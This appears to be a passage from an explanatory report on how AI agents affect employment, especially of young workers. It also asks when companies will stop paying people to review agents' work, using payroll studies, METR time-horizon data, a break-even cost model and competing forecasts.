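Later evidence on software comes mostly from payroll data. ADP Research, part of the largest American payroll company, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than in January 2018. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's monthly records of millions of workers to examine who was affected. It ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, divided them into five groups, and compared employment by age.

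Employment fell among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in other occupations, up from 15 per cent in July 2025. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed of five occupation groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three.

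In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly *Canaries Dashboard* showed that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen substantially since ChatGPT appeared. It had fallen modestly for slightly older developers and grown for the rest. Employment of customer service representatives followed a similar pattern. AI can do little of the work of home health aides, and among them employment grew most for the youngest workers.

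Two results suggest why young workers are more affected. Young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where, according to usage data, people tend to hand Claude whole tasks rather than work through them with the model. Employment has also fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while it has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice.

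An experiment with German managers supports the idea that the type of work matters more than the worker's age. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 firms between June and August 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. The questionnaire randomly described this work either as standardised, such as data maintenance and recurring customer enquiries, or as needing judgement, such as individual recommendations and more complex enquiries. Managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

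The average was 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point lower for the complex work. Managers also rated human review of the AI's output at 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised work, and only 0.15 points higher for complex work. These are stated intentions about a hypothetical case, so they show how managers think about the choice, not how many beginners they will hire. The result also depends on current AI, and complexity will protect fewer beginners if models become better at work that needs judgement.

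### Interest rates, over-hiring and work that can move

ChatGPT appeared while interest rates were rising and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, so a fall in jobs after November 2022 could have other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues address this by comparing workers of the same age, at the same firm and in the same month, who are more and less exposed to AI. If higher interest rates make a firm reduce hiring equally in both groups, the comparison is unaffected. In November 2025, this method still showed a fall of about 16 per cent among the youngest workers in the most exposed occupations.

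Using the same method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) that the fall in employment becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that something other than AI caused at least part of the earlier decline, including some of the losses among young software developers. They also find that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, but their data on this are coarse and do not distinguish young workers from old. The gap continued to widen long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the main cause.

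Over-hiring during the pandemic can't explain why the employment of young workers in exposed occupations, relative to other young workers, fell below its pre-pandemic level. It had already returned to roughly that level by November 2022, and then fell further. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and computer occupations, where the hiring boom was strongest.

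Offshoring is harder to rule out. A firm that moves programming abroad but keeps its other American staff would show the same pattern within the firm as one that replaces programmers with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this in their 2025 version by looking separately at occupations that are hard to do remotely or outsource, and found a similar pattern. However, Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which found that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be ones people can do from home. When Lambert and Schindler accounted for both, the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring weakened. Beginners may be harder to train at a distance, so remote work could reduce junior hiring even without offshoring.

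Newer data have strengthened other caveats. The gap among young workers shrinks when the analysis accounts for education, and some of the difference in trends predates widespread use of generative AI. After improvements to the data in 2026, the within-firm comparison still pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to the choice of method. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, although administrative data from the Census Bureau show broadly similar patterns by age and industry. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

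### Studies that find little or no effect

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 compared with previous summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. If AI were shutting beginners out of work altogether, the effect would likely show up among recent graduates. The study focused on summer because new graduates enter the job market then, and their unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

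The official unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work recently, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included graduates who wanted a job but were not searching. This rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but it also showed no significant increase in 2026. They did find some sign that unemployment had risen more in occupations where people could work remotely. A household survey reaches few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest increase.

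Unemployment can stay the same while young people lose access to particular occupations, as when automatic exchanges replaced young telephone operators. Young people's employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI, which suggests that something similar may be happening now. If so, Fairlie and Wu's result and the ADP figures can both be right. But unemployment figures would not show whether graduates were taking worse jobs.

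Results from other countries are mixed. Rost and Stephany cite a Swedish study that found falling employment or hiring among young workers in exposed occupations. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative but statistically insignificant link for people aged 20 to 29 and thought the recession was the main cause of young workers' difficulties. Ando and colleagues found that online job advertisements in 110 economies fell in AI-exposed occupations compared with others after ChatGPT appeared, but not significantly more for junior jobs than for senior ones. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners, though advertisements are an imperfect record of who gets hired.

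The largest estimate of missing jobs is also one of the least useful for identifying a cause. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, whose researchers calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, which the researchers themselves doubt because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 jobs, or roughly 2 per cent, since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. This 2 per cent fall is far below the 20 per cent used here to date past collapses.

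### Signs of the flip in each occupation

The three occupations differ in whether work around the AI grew before jobs fell:

| | Freelance translators | Customer service representatives | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did edge work grow first? | Not between May 2022 and the release of ChatGPT | Unclear, though employment of older staff grew | Yes, human review of AI-written code grew up to early 2026 |
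| Did pay fall before employment? | Earnings and jobs fell together | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| How did people lose work? | Clients hired freelancers less often | Mainly fewer hires of young people | Mainly fewer hires of young people |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report pay and hiring separately for each exposed occupation, so the findings for customer service and software are for all exposed occupations combined. Their pay data also leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income and may have fallen even if base pay did not.

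For translators, the growth phase may have come earlier. Google Translate and similar services were in common use before ChatGPT, and their cheap rough translations may already have created work for people who corrected them. Data that start in 2022 cannot show this. But translators lost jobs after the release of both versions of ChatGPT, even though the unaffected group was probably doing badly too. AI was most likely already a substitute for freelance translators, at least, in 2023.

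In software, the fall in young workers' employment does not by itself show that the flip has happened. Junior developers do much of the routine coding that agents now do, while senior developers specify and review it. Junior developers may be like the hauliers in the freight example, and senior developers like the delivery workers. If so, growing employment of older developers would mean that AI still complements the edge work. Customer service may be similar if older staff handle the difficult calls that AI passes on, but employment figures by age do not show which tasks they do.

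A less hopeful reading is that employers are reducing the whole occupation, starting with new entrants, as happened with telephone operators and farm horses. Young developers' pay did not fall before hiring did, so they did not get the warning that falling pay gave hand weavers at least 13 years ahead. Pay may not have fallen first because employers rarely cut salaries, or because young graduates can find other jobs and so will not accept less.

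The two readings differ in what they predict for experienced workers. If experienced developers are doing complementary work, employers should want more of them as AI spreads. Rost and Stephany expected German managers to say this, but 25 per cent of the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced staff over the next two years, and 10 per cent expected it to increase. For beginners, about 31 per cent expected a reduction and about 5 per cent an increase. Most expected no change in either group.

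## Estimating when human review of AI agents will end

How long companies will pay people to check the work of AI agents depends largely on a comparison that a manager could make on a sheet of paper. A review is worth its cost as long as

*catch rate × error rate × damage per error > cost of a review*.

The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds, and the error rate is the share of the agents' tasks that contain an error. The damage is the harm an error causes if it isn't caught.

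### A worked example

Suppose a review costs $40, reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through costs $2,500. If 16 per cent of tasks contain an error, the average review prevents 0.8 × 0.16 × $2,500 = $320 of damage. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it prevents $40, so below that rate review costs more than it saves. If the error rate halves every four months, it reaches 2 per cent in 12 months.

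Suppose also that the agents do 1,000 tasks a month, that this number doubles every six months, and that each task takes half an hour to check. Review then takes 500 hours a month at the start and 2,000 just before it ends. The result depends heavily on the damage:

| Damage per error | Error rate at which review stops paying | Time until then | Review hours a month just before |
|---|---|---|---|
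| $250 | 20% | Already past | – |
| $2,500 | 2% | 12 months | 2,000 |
| $25,000 | 0.2% | About 25 months | About 9,300 |

If each error costs $2,500, reviewers' hours quadruple in a year while the value of each review falls by seven-eighths. Their pay need not change, because the company pays $40 for a review whether it prevents $320 of damage or $41. Someone tracking only hours and pay would therefore get no warning, but the company's records of what reviewers catch would show that human review was nearing its end.

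Each doubling of the damage from an error, or halving of the cost of a review, extends human review by four months. Software that halved checking time would move the end of review from month 12 to month 16, but lower peak review time from 2,000 hours a month to about 1,600. Faster checking raises the peak only if the number of tasks grows faster than the error rate falls.

When tasks differ in how much damage a mistake would cause, review hours can fall sharply and then rise again. Suppose a mistake would cause $250 of damage on 60 per cent of tasks, $2,500 on 30 per cent and $25,000 on 10 per cent. The company reviews the two costlier groups, which takes 200 hours a month at first and 800 by month 12. Then it stops reviewing the $2,500 tasks, and review drops to 200 hours. But the number of $25,000 tasks keeps growing, and by month 25 reviewing them takes about 930 hours a month. Anyone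 who concluded after month 12 that review was ending would have been a year too early.

### From task length to error rates

The four-month halving time is invented. The best-known evidence on the real pace comes from METR, which gives AI agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that skilled people have also attempted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works.

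*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

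Even people close to the data have struggled to predict the next few months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess looked much too conservative. The November figure is close to her original guess, but METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

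#### Why a 50 per cent success rate says little about rare errors

A company that stops reviewing agents' work once their error rate falls to 2 per cent needs agents that succeed 98 per cent of the time. METR does not report a time horizon for 99 per cent success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Estimates of how long a task an AI agent can do reliably vary widely when they are extrapolated from its 50 per cent success rate, because they depend on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that making a task ten times longer lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.08. At that rate, a model that succeeds half the time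 on 27-hour tasks would succeed 98 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 24 seconds. If the log-odds fell twice as fast, it would reach 98 per cent on tasks of about 26 minutes.

The same curves link the doubling time for task length to a halving time for errors. When the horizon doubles, a task of fixed length becomes half as long relative to the horizon, which raises its log-odds of success by 0.33 on the first curve and 0.65 on the steeper one. Halving an already low error rate takes a rise of about 0.69. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, errors would therefore halve every 7.7 months on the first curve and every 3.8 months on the steeper one. The worked example's halving time of four months is near the fast end of that range. At 7.7 months, the example's 12 months would become about two years. These estimates assume that the curves keep their shape at high success rates, which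 nobody has measured, but METR expects a similar trend there because the trends at 50 and 80 per cent are similar.

Errors also cluster in certain tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent fails at half of the tasks in the most difficult tenth and never fails at the others. Its overall error rate is 5 per cent, but a company that can recognise the difficult tasks needs to review only those, which cuts review hours by 90 per cent without any improvement in the agent.

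The company has to check a sample itself to find out whether errors are rare enough. If reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen tasks, the true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 2 per cent takes 150 tasks without an error, and 0.2 per cent takes 1,500. At $40 each, checking 1,500 tasks costs $60,000.

#### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check whether they were completed successfully. METR compares an agent with an 8-hour horizon to a new employee or outside contractor who knows little about the project, not to an experienced employee. The November update also included tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI models useful, and models were worse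 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble reviewing more than coding.

Evidence from workplaces supports this. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how agents do the company's own research work. Without help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on the training of new models but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

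The writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, at 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He had to convert scores on a different index into METR's hours, so the exact ratios are doubtful, and some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone. However, the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the ratios were well off.

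If 54 per cent of tasks fail today, as in OpenAI's two-to-four-hour group, the error rate in the worked example would take about 19 months to reach 2 per cent, even if it halved every four months. However, not every failed task is a costly error, because an agent that reports it is stuck does much less damage than one that delivers a plausible wrong answer.

### The rising tide

Mertens and colleagues studied a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the O*NET database, had 41 language models attempt examples of them, and collected over 60,000 ratings from people experienced in the work. A rating of at least 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

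The study contrasts two patterns of progress. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a narrow set of tasks. In a rising tide, it improves gradually at most tasks together. The ratings fit a rising tide. Making a task ten times longer lowered the share of acceptable answers by only about 6.6 percentage points, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models gave acceptable answers about 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

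Mertens and colleagues calculate from the same ratings that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures can be right, because if success hardly depends on length, a small improvement lets models match their old success rate on much longer tasks. Reviewers should care about the failure rate, which took far longer to halve than the four months in the worked example.

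At that pace, a failure rate of 30 per cent in late 2025 would fall to 2 per cent in about 2034 to 2036. Mertens and colleagues project that models will do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030 and could do them almost perfectly by 2035, judged by the standard of an average worker. They regard this as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

Going from 16 to 2 per cent would take more than six years, and the task volumes in the worked example could not keep growing for that long. By then, review would need over 4 million hours a month, the work of nearly 30,000 people. Long before that, reviewers would become scarce and expensive, and the company would leave much of the output unchecked or have AI check it, as the software company that doubled its output did.

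Several features of the study make it a poor guide to today's agents. The newest models in it date from 2025. Each prompt contained all the information needed, which helped the models, but they could not open files, use software or ask questions, which held them back. The researchers kept only tasks on which they expected a language model to save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time.

It is unclear why METR's tasks show a much steeper curve. Mertens and colleagues found that METR's inclusion of very short tasks did not explain it. They think the more likely reason is that METR uses software and research problems with definite answers, while ordinary office work is more varied. If so, human review of code could end sooner than review of legal advice or management reports. Legal tasks had the lowest share of acceptable answers in the study, at about 50 per cent.

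As in the O-ring model, gradual improvement in AI can lead to a sudden switch from human to AI work. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) model a company that gives each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less after allowing for the risk of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation. The company switches the whole task to AI once the AI costs less, as happens at the end of the worked example.

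### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on the true error rate, but a company knows only about the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose 4 per cent of tasks contain an error and half of these errors go unnoticed for years. The company measures 2 per cent and stops reviewing too soon. Having two people check the same sample separately gives a better estimate. If one finds 24 errors, the other finds 20 and 16 are on both lists, the second person found two-thirds of the first one's errors. That suggests the second person found about two-thirds of all errors, so the total is about 30, two more than the 28 the pair found. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same errors.

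The average damage per error is just as hard to estimate when a few errors are ruinous. If one error in a thousand costs $2 million, the average rises from $2,500 to about $4,500, and the break-even error rate falls from 2 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. But a company that lets through a hundred errors a year can expect one that large only about once a decade.

Reviewers may also lose skill as errors become rare, like the control-room operators whom Bainbridge studied. If their catch rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, the break-even error rate would double and review would end in month 8, even though the agents had improved no faster. Once review ends, the company stops learning how often its agents fail, so it might not notice if a new model or a change in the work made errors more common.

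A legal duty can keep people reviewing after review is no longer worth its cost, as payment rules have done for radiologists. If the law required a person to sign off on every task in the worked example, review would take 8,000 hours a month by the end of the second year. The company would then have a strong reason to spend less time on each task. Replacing a half-hour check with a two-minute signature would cut the total to about 530 hours a month.

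Reorganising costs money too. A company that stops human review may need better automatic tests, new contracts and insurance, but Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay assume for some of their results that switching costs almost nothing. In the worked example, stopping review would save about $127,000 a month by month 16, so even a million-dollar reorganisation would pay for itself within a year. The Bell System took decades to automate its exchanges, partly because the small ones would have saved so little. Such long delays become less likely inside one large company as its number of tasks grows, but small firms may still face them. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass quotes Neil Thompson, one of the MIT researchers, who says the "last mile problem is a big deal" because so many pieces have to come together in a workplace.

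Companies can also remove people too early and then change their minds. According to pushandutt's *How to AI?*, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that AI had replaced about 700 customer service staff, then began hiring people again 15 months later because service had got worse. Its first calculation had left out damage that showed up only in customers' experience.

#### Firms copying one another

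One firm's decision to keep or replace its specialists can change whether human review is profitable at other firms. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that either keep a team of specialists who work with AI or replace the team with pay-per-use AI. Customers pay more for the team's work because the specialists check and adapt it.

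Suppose a team costs 100 and lets a firm keep 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, while a firm without a team keeps 70 cents. If every firm keeps its team, customers spend 550 at each one. A firm then earns 395 with a team and would earn 385 without one, so nobody automates. If every firm automates, workers lose their wages and spending falls to 480. A firm now earns 336 and would earn 332 if it rebuilt its team, so nobody rebuilds, even though every firm earned more before automation.

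Which of the two outcomes occurs can depend on what firms expect each other to do. Reversing staff cuts is also expensive because firms have to recruit and train new people. The argument is strongest where firms sell to people employed by other nearby firms. A software company with customers around the world loses almost no sales when a nearby business cuts staff, though it may still copy a rival that has cut its prices by dropping human review.

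### Short and long forecasts

Dario Amodei has said since May 2025 that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. Silicon Continent reports that he later gave the same range on Fox News, which would make the deadline later. So far the job loss is much smaller. Young Americans in the most exposed occupations have seen a 19 per cent loss relative to people their age in other occupations, and AI may explain only part of that.

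Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a tighter forecast in February 2026, telling the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. The MIT ratings suggest that models could already do most text-based tasks acceptably in 2025 if somebody supplied the information. Full automation would require employers to hand those tasks over unchecked, and the failure rates at OpenAI make that look unlikely by August 2027. His forecast is also about tasks, so it could come true while many of the jobs survive.

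The shortest forecasts concern AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. In August, the group member with the shortest forecast had given a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. The forecasters moved their estimates earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

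By their definition, this point arrives when a company would prefer a team of only AI researchers to a team of only the best human researchers working without AI. The definition does not compare either team with a mixed one, so people could still be worth paying as reviewers. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, sets a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but describes it as working under human supervision.

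Economists who expect slower change often point to *weak links*, the tasks that hold back everything else. According to pushandutt, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti simulate economies in which machines improve faster than people. In these simulations, even if AI becomes extremely good at most tasks, the shrinking set that still needs people limits total output, so income per person rises only modestly above its trend for quite a while.

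A simplified economy shows why. Suppose producing anything takes the same fixed mix of tasks, AI does some of them at no cost, and workers move freely to the rest. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its original level.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output compared with no AI | Extra growth a year if this takes ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 7% |
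| 90% | 10 times | 26% |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% |

Economic growth is modest while AI does few tasks and becomes explosive only if AI takes over nearly all of them quickly. The short and long forecasts therefore differ on how quickly AI will take over the last tasks. METR's trend and the speed-up at Anthropic support the short forecasts, because AI that improves AI research could shorten the time needed to automate the difficult tasks. The failures on judgement tasks and on OpenAI's own coding support the long forecasts, as does the time firms take to separate the tasks in a strong bundle.

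The weak-link argument gives more reason to expect that people will keep working than that they will keep reviewing. In the simplified economy, everyone keeps a job until AI can do every task, but people may have to leave tasks one by one. Human review could therefore end suddenly in a particular occupation even if the economy grows slowly, and Suleyman and Jones and Tonetti could all be right.

### Measurements to track

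Companies could collect most of the following figures now. The readings matter most when several of them agree.

| Measurement | Reading that suggests review will last | Reading that suggests it is ending |
|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented by the average review, divided by its cost | Several times the cost, and steady | Close to the cost, and falling |
| Errors in a random sample that two people check separately | Above the break-even rate, or each person keeps finding errors the other missed | Below it, in a sample large enough to be sure |
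| Time for the error rate to halve on the same kind of task | Years | Months |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch | Steady | Falling, in which case review may end before the agents deserve it |
| Pay of experienced reviewers compared with similar workers | Rising | Falling while review hours still grow |
| What laws and insurers require | A person examines each case | A signature, a sample or a check by another AI is enough |
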